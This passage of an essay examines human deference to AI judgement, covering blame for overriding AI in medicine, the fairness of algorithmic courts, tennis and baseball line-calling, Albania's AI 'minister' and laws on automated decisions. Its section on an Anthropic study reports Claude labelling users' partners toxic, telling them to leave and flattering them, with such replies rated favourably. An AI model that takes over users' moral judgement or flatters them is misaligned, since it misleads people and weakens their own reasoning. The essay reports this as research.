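(1 − r) × B_o < r × B_f, which rearranges to r > B_o / (B_o + B_f).

If wrongly overriding the machine and wrongly following it bring equal blame, the threshold for overriding is a 0.5 probability of being right, and people minimize their expected blame by going with whichever is more likely to be right. If a wrong override brings three units of blame and wrongly following brings one, the threshold rises to 0.75. A radiologist who is 70% likely to be right then expects 0.9 units of blame from overriding and 0.7 from following, so she follows. Over 100 such disagreements, she would be right 70 times if she always overrode the machine and 30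 times if she always followed it, so minimizing her blame would lead to 40 fewer correct diagnoses.

The calculation assumes that she cares only about blame, knows how likely she is to be right and gets no credit for a good decision. Most radiologists also care about their patients, which would make them more willing to override the machine than the formula suggests, as would credit for catching its mistakes. Tobia and colleagues note a related limit to their own results, which concern only what happens after a patient has been harmed. They say that a doctor who is confident the advice would hurt the patient could and should let that outweigh the legal incentive.

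The formula also assumes that every mistake comes to light. If wrong overrides came to light three times as often as mistakes made by following the machine, the threshold would be 0.75 even if people blamed both equally. In the ethics committee's case, if the system recommends withdrawing treatment and the committee agrees, the man dies and nobody learns whether he would have woken. If the committee overrides the system and he never wakes, everyone can see that the prognosis was right. Members who thought only about being proved wrong would never override such a recommendation, however sure they were, though the hope of seeing him wake might change their minds.

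The juror studies suggest that blame is less lopsided than three to one. A crude measure of blame is the distance between a decision's average rating and the top of the scale. For standard-dose advice in 2020, blame was 3.13 for rejecting the advice and 1.23 for accepting it, which gives a threshold of 0.72. Some of the blame for rejecting the advice was for giving an unusual dose, since rejecting standard advice meant giving one. The other seven comparisons in the table give thresholds between 0.48 and 0.64. In the radiology figures, three-quarters of jurors sided against the radiologist who contradicted the AI and half sided against the one who missed the bleed when the AI missed it too, which gives a threshold of about 0.6.

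On these numbers, a doctor who was 70% likely to be right should override the machine in every case but one. The estimates are rough, because the top of a rating scale may not mean zero blame and the radiologist who agreed with the AI wasn't going against her own judgement. Jurors might be harsher on someone who had suspected a bleed but deferred to the machine, which would lower the threshold. But doctors also answer to people other than jurors. Tacconelli and colleagues point out that malpractice norms can influence doctors through hospital policies and insurers, and a hospital that made doctors explain every override in writing would raise the threshold.

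The formula also shows that reducing blame doesn't always make overriding the AI safer relative to agreeing with it. Suppose that publishing the AI's error rates cut the share of jurors against the radiologist from a half to a third when she agreed with the AI, and from three-quarters to a half when she contradicted it. She would be better off in both cases, but the threshold would still be 0.6. A first reading without the AI looks more promising, because it makes a wrong override in particular seem more forgivable.

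Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, found that radiologists in one hospital system at first rejected 30% of an AI's positive findings of a blood clot in the lung, but only 12% by the second year. Fear of blame could have caused this fall, but so could learning that the AI was usually right.

### Why a human judge still seems fairer

Outside medicine, researchers have mostly asked whether the process seems fair. This matters for legitimacy because one reason people obey the law is that they think its procedures are fair. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) told 1,710 Americans about a man who was refused a refund on a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. They also varied whether a person or an algorithm made the decision, whether the man had a hearing, and whether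 he could work out how the decision-maker had reached it.

Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and on average they rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the person. A second experiment, with about 5,000 people and only the bail case, found a gap of 0.58. Both gaps are modest, but the second experiment was large enough that its result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

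The first experiment gives no firm evidence that people resist algorithms more in moral decisions than in factual ones. The gap was somewhat larger for sentencing, which involves weighing blame and character, than for the camera case, which is about a smudge (0.56 against 0.35). But the experiment was too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

In the second experiment, a hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.29 points, and reasoning that John could follow raised it by about as much. Both helped the algorithm and the human judge to a similar extent, so offering them in every court would leave the human advantage roughly unchanged. But an algorithm that held a hearing and reasoned intelligibly would score about the same as a human judge who did neither, since the two gains add up to 0.58 points. Chen and colleagues suggest this as a possible reform where people currently get no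 hearing. Reasons may also help outside the courts. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the human-automation fairness gap*, argue that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia think the gap might shrink as AI becomes more accurate, though this is less certain. They asked participants how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether he would feel he'd had a chance to speak. In an exploratory analysis, beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than beliefs about understanding or being heard. If people prefer human judges mainly because they expect them to make fewer mistakes, an algorithm with a good enough record could change their minds.

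That would fit the erosion hypothesis well, but the experiments didn't test it. Every participant read that the decision-maker, human or machine, was highly competent, and nobody saw an algorithm with a better record than a judge. The analysis also can't establish what caused what. Someone repelled by the idea of a robot court may rate its accuracy lower for that reason, and then a better record wouldn't change her mind. A proper test would show people a judge's record and an algorithm's, and vary how much better the algorithm's was.

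### A human who barely looks

Courts can also combine a judge with an algorithm. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested these hybrid decisions in two experiments with 7,651 people, again using sentencing, bail and arbitration. Adding a human with the final say eliminated the fairness gap.

NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* describes an earlier version of the experiment, in which the judge reviewed the case either thoroughly or briefly. In the published results, the fairness gap disappeared even when she gave the case minimal scrutiny. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal check by a person could make a badly flawed algorithm acceptable to the public. The judge's involvement removed the whole gap among white and conservative participants, but only part of it among Black liberals.

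This helps explain how people can prefer human deciders and still punish those who depart from a machine that proved right. In the court experiments, participants judged a procedure and never found out whether John would have fled or reoffended. The mock jurors knew that the patient had come to harm and, in the versions that produced the most blame, that the machine had been right. Someone can consistently want a person to make the decision and be angry when that person ignores a correct warning. Hindsight may also explain part of the anger, since the radiologist had to decide without knowing whether the machine was right.

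In a hybrid court, though, both attitudes would encourage the judge to agree with the algorithm. If she glances at its recommendation and signs, most people will consider the process fair. If she departs from it and things go badly, they may blame her more than if she had followed it. She might then keep the final say for her whole career but almost never overrule the algorithm, without the public thinking any less of human judges. A survey that asked only whether people trusted judges would not detect the change.

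Applying the juror studies of medical scans to criminal sentencing is still a guess, because those studies were about mistakes that somebody could later identify. Nobody can check a judge's leniency in the same way. But if the judge gave John a lighter sentence than the algorithm recommended and he robbed another bank after his release, many people would think the algorithm had been right. They would be treating a correct prediction about reoffending as if it settled what he had deserved.

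## What records of use and studies of lost skill show

Measuring how often people ask a machine to settle a real moral question requires records of actual use, because mock jurors and online panels respond to invented cases. The companies that run chatbots have such records. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper found that people very rarely hand their moral judgement over to Claude entirely. Smaller requests for a verdict are more common, and users tend to give above-average ratings to conversations in which Claude provides one.

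### How Claude graded conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues drew a random sample of consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out those with little bearing on the question, such as coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 graded each of the remaining 110,000 or so as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. To protect privacy, models summarised the conversations in this sample and grouped similar ones, and no researcher read the originals.

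Three of the scales concern distortion. A conversation could distort a user's beliefs about reality if, for instance, Claude agrees that a neighbour is spying on her through the television. It could distort her value judgements if she lets Claude decide what is right or who is a good person, and her actions if she lets Claude make choices that ought to express her own values, such as how to word a breakup message.

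Under the grading instructions, for example, a conversation counts as mild for value judgements if the user asks once whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates and Claude says it was. One in which the user asks about divorce, parenting, career and politics, and adds that he trusts Claude's judgement more than his own, counts as severe. A conversation doesn't count if Claude only agrees with a moral judgement the user has already made.

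These grades measure only the potential for distortion. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls prescriptions and knows more than the patient, so she could mislead the patient, but most doctors don't. The table shows how often Claude conversations reached each grade, using approximate rates that Anthropic published alongside the study.

| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
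|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the scale with a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. At the paper's rates, about 48,000 of those conversations would have severe potential for value-judgement distortion, and nearly half a million more would have moderate potential. They expect rates to differ a lot between chatbots, so these numbers give only a sense of scale.

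The severe rates are also less certain than the size of the sample suggests. On 50 conversations that people also graded, Opus 4.5 gave the same grade as they did 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Errors of one level can substantially inflate the severe count because severe is the rarest grade. If 1,000 conversations deserved a moderate grade and 100 a severe one, a grader that placed 5% of the moderate ones a level too high would add 50 to the severe count, overstating it by half. The first filter errs toward undercounting. In a separate test, it removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus 4.5 graded moderate or severe for distortion.

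Anthropic used its own models to study its own product, and it has obvious reasons to prefer a reassuring answer. A Claude grader may miss Claude's flattery if it tends to rate that flattery as reasonable. In the company's favour, the results don't make it look especially good, and Sharma and colleagues published their grading instructions so that others can run the same analysis on other chatbots. But the conversations are private, so outsiders can't check the grades.

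### What users asked for

Software development came up in about 40% of conversations, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion. Relationships and lifestyle came up much less often, but about 8% of those conversations had that potential. Many of Claude's users are programmers, so a chatbot with fewer of them might get a larger share of personal questions.

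The conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements mostly concerned people in the user's life. Users asked who was right, or whether they had done wrong. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", divided blame in percentages and told people to leave. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely argued with them. By contrast, three of the four models in Ayad and Mitra's tests usually avoided taking sides in a quarrel. The tests used invented disputes, whereas some of these users kept asking over 200 or more exchanges.

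Some of this is surely moral deference, but people also put such questions to friends, priests and advice columnists, and the study has no comparison group. Someone who asks "am I wrong?" may only want reassurance from whoever is available. Sharma and colleagues also say that deference isn't harmful in itself. Testing the erosion hypothesis would require knowing whom these people used to ask and whether they now think less of those advisers. The closest evidence comes from users who depended heavily on Claude. Some of them dismissed therapy or family as no help, and about a quarter had no working human support. They may have lost faith in people because Claude seemed better, but they may equally have turned to Claude because people had already failed them.

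The scale for treating the AI as an authority sounds closest to perceived legitimacy, and I would trust it least.

This is the only scale on which severe cases outnumber moderate ones. In one group of severe cases, users addressed Claude as "Master", but the group included role-play and stock phrases embedded in computer code. When Sharma and colleagues sorted 539 of these conversations by role, Claude's most common role was expert or mentor. In the next most common arrangement, the user was the master and Claude the servant, the opposite of what the scale is meant to measure.

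People who treat an AI as an authority do seem to be more influenced by it. In conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, the more users treated Claude as an authority, the more often they showed signs of having adopted a false belief or acted against their own values. But people in a crisis might be more likely both to defer and to act rashly, so deference may not be the cause. Krügel's participants also followed ChatGPT's advice without seeing it as much of an authority.

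Signs of actual distortion were rare. About 1 conversation in 2,100 had signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and about 1 in 5,600 had signs that the user had acted against their values. Some people sent a message that Claude had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found no case of actual distortion in value judgements, but they were very unlikely to find one, because their method relies on the user noticing the change and mentioning it in the same conversation. People whose values have shifted may not notice.

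Experiments can better detect such shifts, and Sharma and colleagues cite two. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that writing with the help of an opinionated language model shifted the opinions people expressed in the text. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that talking to a flattering model about a real quarrel made people less willing to repair it.

### Why users' approval matters

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average on all three scales. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief also received a higher share than average. Ratings were below average where users had apparently acted against their own values, partly because the method identifies such actions mainly by the user's regret.

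A company that trains its models on approval could therefore end up with a chatbot that takes over more of its users' judgement, without anyone at the company wanting that. To test one part of this process, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw Claude into deciding for the user. They generated up to 32 answers to each and picked the best using a preference model, which scores answers during training. This one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking from more answers made little difference to how often the chosen one took over the user's judgement. The preference model didn't favour such answers as users did, at least not strongly, but it did little to discourage them.

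Sharma and colleagues also graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Personal topics became more common, but the share also rose within those topics, so the shift in topics can't explain all of the increase.

A change in who gives ratings might explain more. Suppose 1,000 users each rate one conversation in a month, and 600 of them do so to complain about wrong answers. Suppose also that 30 of the 1,000 conversations have potential for distortion. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, those 30 conversations rise from 3% to 6% of rated conversations. Sharma and colleagues list this among several possible explanations, including that users have grown more comfortable confiding in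 Claude, and say they can't distinguish between them.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Because Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, they couldn't see whether people who keep asking Claude for verdicts get worse at reaching their own. Losing an ability through lack of practice is called deskilling, and it isn't always a concern. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less in charge of her life. Deskilling matters more when people need the skill to notice that the machine has gone wrong.

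Medicine offers some of the clearest tests, because researchers can count what doctors find. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI can analyse the video and draw a box around anything suspicious. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients have patients who are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so that share is a standard measure of skill.

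The best-known study, by Budzyń and colleagues, appeared in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, it covered only colonoscopies done without AI, by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. This is a drop of six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about two to about ten.

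The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors, with the odds of finding an adenoma 31% lower. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The review notes that the season, a longer trend or a change in the patients could also have lowered the figure, and that three months on either side of AI's introduction is too short to rule these out.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. The study followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

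| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards their combined detection rate was still somewhat higher than at the start, but the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase. That gain almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor had done each colonoscopy. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed, with a confidence interval from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. A loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is quite possible.

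Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If so, deskilling might be real but temporary. A less encouraging explanation is that the experienced Norwegians may not have relied on AI enough to lose any skill. It never improved their results, and some of the doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

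The less experienced doctors had about 17 months between their first phase and their last, so one would expect them to improve with practice. That improvement could have cancelled out any skill they lost because of AI. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, found that unaided detection held steady after AI came into use. This counts against the Polish result, but the doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which would have hidden a loss of skill.

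AI may even help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the records of six doctors and concluded that training with AI had improved trainees' later colonoscopies, though six doctors are too few to settle much. The Polish study is still a good reason to keep checking doctors' unaided work, but the evidence doesn't yet show that AI generally makes doctors worse at finding polyps.

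### Reasoning with and without the tool

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists threats to human autonomy among its systemic risks. According to Computer Weekly, it warns that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and memory, and can encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. The findings on critical thinking are initial, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

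The report connects these effects with "cognitive offloading", which means letting a tool do some of one's mental work. People did this long before AI. A shopper with a written list remembers fewer of the items on it, but her memory may be as good as ever. Automation bias doesn't prove lost ability either, because people show it while they can see the machine's suggestion. It also predates current AI, since some of the research the report cites on it dates from 2000. To show that AI had weakened someone's reasoning, researchers would have to take the tool away, as the colonoscopy studies did, and compare that person with similar people who had never used it.

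### How disuse could justify distrust

If AI does weaken people's unaided judgement, it could start a loop. People practise less and get worse, so others have good reason to trust them less and rely on AI more, which gives people even less practice.

The earlier example of the hospital ethics committee shows how a series of sensible decisions could lead to this. The AI system alone decided 90 of 100 cases correctly, and the committee raised that to 94 by catching four glaring errors. Suppose that after ten years of mostly agreeing with the system, the members catch only two of the four errors and wrongly overrule it in three other cases. They now get 89 right. An auditor would correctly report that the hospital could do better by following the system every time, and the hospital might reasonably take away the committee's final say. The hospital would then get 90 cases right, down from the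 original 94, having handed the decisions to a system that had not improved.

The loop also requires people to notice the decline and respond by using AI more. The colonoscopy studies don't show whether this happens, and their results conflict on whether there is a decline at all. The loop is still a hypothesis for moral judgement, because the colonoscopy researchers counted polyps and adenomas, and Sharma and colleagues didn't test how well anyone judged without Claude.

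Moral judgement may hold up better than polyp detection. A doctor looks for polyps only at work, while nearly everyone has to decide every day what they owe to children, colleagues and strangers, and most of those decisions come too quickly to hand over to an AI. But few people have to weigh a prognosis against what an unconscious man would have wanted. The committee's members learn to do that mainly by doing it, and if they stopped, they would lose the moral understanding that Hills describes.

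The decline would also be hard to see. A missed adenoma may turn up later as a cancer, but a worse moral decision leaves no such evidence. The town could go on trusting the committee for years after its skill had declined, or stop trusting it even though its judgement was as good as ever. Having members write down a provisional verdict before seeing the system's recommendation would help here too, by keeping them in practice and recording how they reasoned on their own.

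## Institutions in which machines already overrule or replace human judgement

From 2006, tennis line judges made their calls before seeing the machine's verdict. A player who disagreed could ask for a check by the camera system Hawk-Eye, and a screen showed the result to the whole stadium. By 2025 Wimbledon had stopped using line judges. Tennis is unusually well documented, so it gives some idea of how authority shifts after an institution accepts that a machine judges better. Courts and governments, which decide questions of value, have formally handed over much less authority than some of their announcements suggest, though officials can come to rely on a machine without any announcement.

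### Umpires who know a machine can overrule them

Hawk-Eye uses images from six to ten cameras to work out where a tennis ball landed. Its makers report an average error of 3.6 mm, for a ball 67 mm wide. Under the original rules, each player could make two or three challenges per set, and successful challenges did not count toward the limit.

In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) studied how the prospect of a public reversal changed tennis officials' first calls. Some tournaments had used Hawk-Eye to record where balls landed before players were allowed to challenge calls, so the researchers could measure mistakes in the same way with and without challenges. They compared 109 men's matches without challenges and 589 with them. The table shows wrong calls per 100 balls that landed within 100 mm of a line.

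| Mistake | No challenges | With challenges: first call | With challenges: final call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball out, called in | 5.61 | 6.19 | 4.10 |
| Ball in, called out | 8.28 | 6.27 | 4.92 |
| Total | 13.89 | 12.46 | 9.02 |

Officials became more likely to call close balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm out, the share they wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm in, the share they wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points.

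The rules for correcting mistakes probably explain this. If officials wrongly call a ball in during a rally, play continues, and a successful challenge settles who won the point. If they wrongly call it out, play stops, and the chair umpire must decide whether the player could have returned the ball, then award the point or order a replay. Players can dispute that decision too. Officials seem to have shifted towards wrongly calling balls in because that mistake was easier to correct. After a reversal, they also tended to avoid repeating the same mistake later in the match, especially if they had wrongly stopped play.

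The comparison has weaknesses. Tournaments did not adopt challenges at random, and when Almog and colleagues looked only at tournaments that appeared under both systems, the shift was smaller and could have been due to chance. They also can't say whether officials would have reacted the same way to a human reviewer. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, reported that umpires had lowered their overall mistake rate. In the 2026 version, the overall fall in first-call mistakes is too small to distinguish from chance once the researchers adjust for the type of shot and match. On serves within 20 mm of the line, officials made more mistakes than before.

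An accurate machine can change human decisions that it has no part in making. If a hospital had an AI system audit its ethics committee's verdicts, the members might gradually come to favour whichever verdict was easier to defend in an audit, even if nobody told them to.

### The afternoon the system was off

In 2025, after nearly 150 years, Wimbledon replaced its line judges with cameras that call every ball automatically. eNCA's *Wimbledon line-calling tech malfunctions* (2025) reports that the men's tour already used such systems at all its events. Wimbledon kept 80 former line judges as assistants on court but gave them no say over calls, according to *you still cannot be serious!* from City St George's.

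On 6 July, on Wimbledon's Centre Court, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from a 5–4 lead in the first set when Sonay Kartal hit a backhand well past the baseline. No call came because an operator had switched off the line-calling system by mistake. The chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, stopped the match. Gulf News' *Wimbledon apologises to Pavlyuchenkova and Kartal for line-call error* reports that he had seen the ball land out. Lethbridge Herald's *Wimbledon says a call on a shot that landed out was missed* (2025) notes that Wimbledon had abolished video review. After consulting a review official, Helwerth had the players replay the point, and Kartal won the game. Pavlyuchenkova told him, "You took the game away from me," but she went on to win the match.

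The system had been off at one end of the court for a whole game and had missed three calls. Wimbledon said in a statement quoted by EssentiallySports (2025) that Helwerth, the official, had made the first two calls himself by eye, unaware that the system was down. Play continued as normal on those two points.

Helwerth was still able to judge a ball, but it was much less clear that he was allowed to. The men's tour had added a rule about failures of the technology after an earlier incident, but the 2025 Grand Slam rulebook had no equivalent. *Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova says she 'gets Jelena Ostapenko's point'* calls it unclear whether an umpire could overrule the technology as he would a line judge. The club said that Helwerth had followed the established process.

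Wimbledon responded by removing the operators' ability to switch off ball tracking, according to Sky Sports. This prevents the same mistake, but it doesn't help an umpire when the cameras fail for another reason. Two days later, the players in a men's quarter-final had to replay a point after another error (RNZ, 2025).

Wimbledon had reorganised around the machine and dropped the alternatives, so when the machine made no call, Helwerth's view as umpire did not settle the point, even though the ball was plainly out. This could happen without anyone losing respect for his eyesight. The case is therefore closer to Kulveit and colleagues' account, in which people lose their role first, than to the erosion hypothesis.

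### Baseball keeps the umpire's call

Major League Baseball took a more cautious approach in 2026. The home-plate umpire still calls every pitch a ball or a strike, and the call stands unless the batter, pitcher or catcher challenges it. The Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) system, which uses the same Hawk-Eye technology, decides challenged calls. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

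Three weeks into the season, players had challenged 2.6% of ball and strike calls and won 54% of those challenges, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*. The automated system had therefore changed about 1.4% of calls. Baseball Reference's later *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) reports a similar success rate across 4,452 challenges, with catchers winning 59% of theirs and batters 47%. TSN's *What we’ve learned so far about ABS* (2026) describes the reaction in the sport as mostly positive.

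Because the human call remains the default, umpires make thousands of calls a week and stay in practice, and a game could continue if the cameras failed. In tennis, however, the challenge system corrected only a third of the wrong "in" calls and about a fifth of the wrong "out" calls. An institution that cares only about accuracy has good reason to replace human judges with machines, as Wimbledon did with its line judges.

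In both sports the machine took over the factual question of where the ball was. Tennis umpires still penalise players and control the match. Baseball also had to redefine the strike zone, which used to depend on how a batter crouched and was judged by eye. The new system needs an exact boundary, so the league set the top of the zone at 53.5% of the player's height. Deseret News (2026) links the tighter zone to a rise in walks, which reached 9.9% in the first month or so, the highest rate since 1950. Hawk-Eye can measure whether a pitch crossed that boundary, but no measurement could show that 53.5% is the right number, so the league had to decide what kind of game it wanted.

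### Albania's minister without powers

Albania appeared to go much further in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a cabinet member in charge of all public procurement. He promised that it would be immune to bribes and favouritism and would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Rama was appealing to people's distrust of officials. In Nyilasy and colleagues' experiments, machines did best in this kind of job, enforcing existing rules where people suspect the human enforcers of selfish motives.

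Diella began as a chatbot that helped citizens use the government's website. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that it was technically still one in February 2026. The actor whose face and voice it uses was suing the government for €1 million, saying she had agreed to their use only for the website assistant. The government rejected her claim.

A year after the announcement, the head of Albania's procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications. The network also found that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). Meanwhile, prosecutors accused senior officials at the agency that built and runs Diella of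 rigging tenders for a criminal group. The tenders under suspicion don't include Diella's own development, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Still, the case weakens the claim that a machine can avoid the failings of the people who run it.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that mention the virtual minister. The decrees had made the prime minister responsible for setting it up and running it. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. It held that the provisions weren't general rules that it could review and that the members lacked standing, so it did not rule on the substance of their complaint.

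According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), the court nevertheless found that Diella has no legal personality or cabinet seat, and that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. Whoever legally holds the power remains answerable for how they use the tool. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that the court wants human oversight and a way to suspend such systems if somebody tampers with the data. Two judges dissented, arguing that only a human being can be a minister, because a minister has to bear political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as one was more than a matter of image.

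At the end of 2026, the decrees remain in force and Diella has a title but no legal power. Rama has moderated his claims. In September he described Diella at the United Nations as an AI instrument, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). When he announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, he said that anyone with concerns could check the process by hand, as Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports.

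Rama has also announced that Albania is testing AI modules in the legal departments of its administration and plans to extend them to every level, according to *Албания подготвя национална програма за изкуствен интелект*. This may matter more, because no decree names these modules as ministers and there will be little outward sign when a legal department accepts their drafts.

### Arbitrators and judges who use AI

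Private arbitration has moved further than government. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that both sides agree to settle on documents alone. The system analyses the claims and drafts a reasoned award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and signs. The human arbitrator remains answerable for the decision. Both sides have also consented to the process, which partly answers Estlund's question about what makes the expert the boss. That consent may be missing in the case of the man on the ventilator, whose daughters disagree about what he would have wanted and may also disagree about who should decide.

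Consent to machine judgement matters because parties who never gave it can object. In 2025 a consumer asked a federal court in California to set aside an arbitration award against him, alleging that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to do his reasoning. The allegation was unproven at that stage, but it shows that people who agree to a human arbitrator expect that person to do the reasoning.

Ordinary courts have made no comparable transfer, though judges do use language models. In early 2023 a Colombian judge quoted ChatGPT in a ruling that an insurer had to cover an autistic child's treatment. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in 2024 and found no violation of due process, because the judge had consulted ChatGPT after reaching his decision. It said that AI may assist judges but may not replace them, and asked for guidelines. The court relied heavily on the order of events,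 which outsiders can seldom check.

In the United States, two federal judges withdrew rulings in 2025 that contained serious errors, including quotations that didn't exist. They later told the Senate that members of their staff had used AI tools to draft the rulings. Each judge had the sole power to decide and was accountable for the result, but the errors were still issued under their signatures. A judge's signature is therefore weak evidence that the judge exercised their own judgement.

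Politicians face a similar suspicion. When Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked AI tools for a second opinion, critics objected that nobody had voted for ChatGPT. He had given away no power, so the complaint was about influence. It suggests that at least some of the public still wanted the judgement to be his.

### Twenty-six minutes a day

Civil services may change most through software that nobody thinks of as making decisions. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants an AI assistant for tasks such as drafting and summarising. The users estimated that it saved them about 26 minutes a day, or nearly two weeks a year. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial of the same assistant and found no solid evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive.

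An essay in Social Europe uses the 26 minutes to argue that if fewer people can produce the same output, managers will cut posts, starting with junior ones because AI can most easily match their work. But juniors develop judgement by doing that work, learning which precedent fits an odd case or which budget line hides a problem. The department will not notice this loss at first because its briefings will still arrive on time.

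The delay could last ten years. For example, a hypothetical ministry employs 100 junior officials, and after ten years about 20 of them are good enough to advise ministers on hard cases. If it cuts the junior posts to 40 and the same proportion succeed, it will have eight such advisers ten years later. Until then, its senior staff will be people trained before the cut, and its annual reports will show lower costs and steady output.

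The essay doesn't identify an institution where this has already happened, and saving 26 minutes a day is far from abolishing a post. The remaining juniors might also learn faster if AI took over the dullest work and left them more time with experienced colleagues. That would depend on managers using the saved time for training, which they may not do in a ministry under pressure to cut costs. The essay proposes that institutions regularly test what their staff can do without AI, which it says almost none of them record.

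If the argument is right, the ministry would lose the ability to make good judgements before anyone decided that a machine should make them instead. It might then have good reason to defer to the machine, just as the hospital in the earlier example had good reason to take the final say away from an out-of-practice committee.

### Laws that reserve decisions for people

Several legislatures have instead restricted decisions made by machines alone. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. In September 2026 California banned employers from letting AI alone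 decide to fire someone.

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require developers to build those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

These laws suggest that institutions do not simply hand decisions over to better machines, and they are a peaceful form of the resistance that Jedlička expects. How much protection they give depends largely on what "solely" and "alone" mean. An employer could have a manager click "approve" on each dismissal and argue that a human had decided.

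European courts have started to examine how much people contribute to the decisions they formally approve. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam considered the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the staff's role had been little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Examining the human contribution is the right test, but it is expensive to apply case by case.

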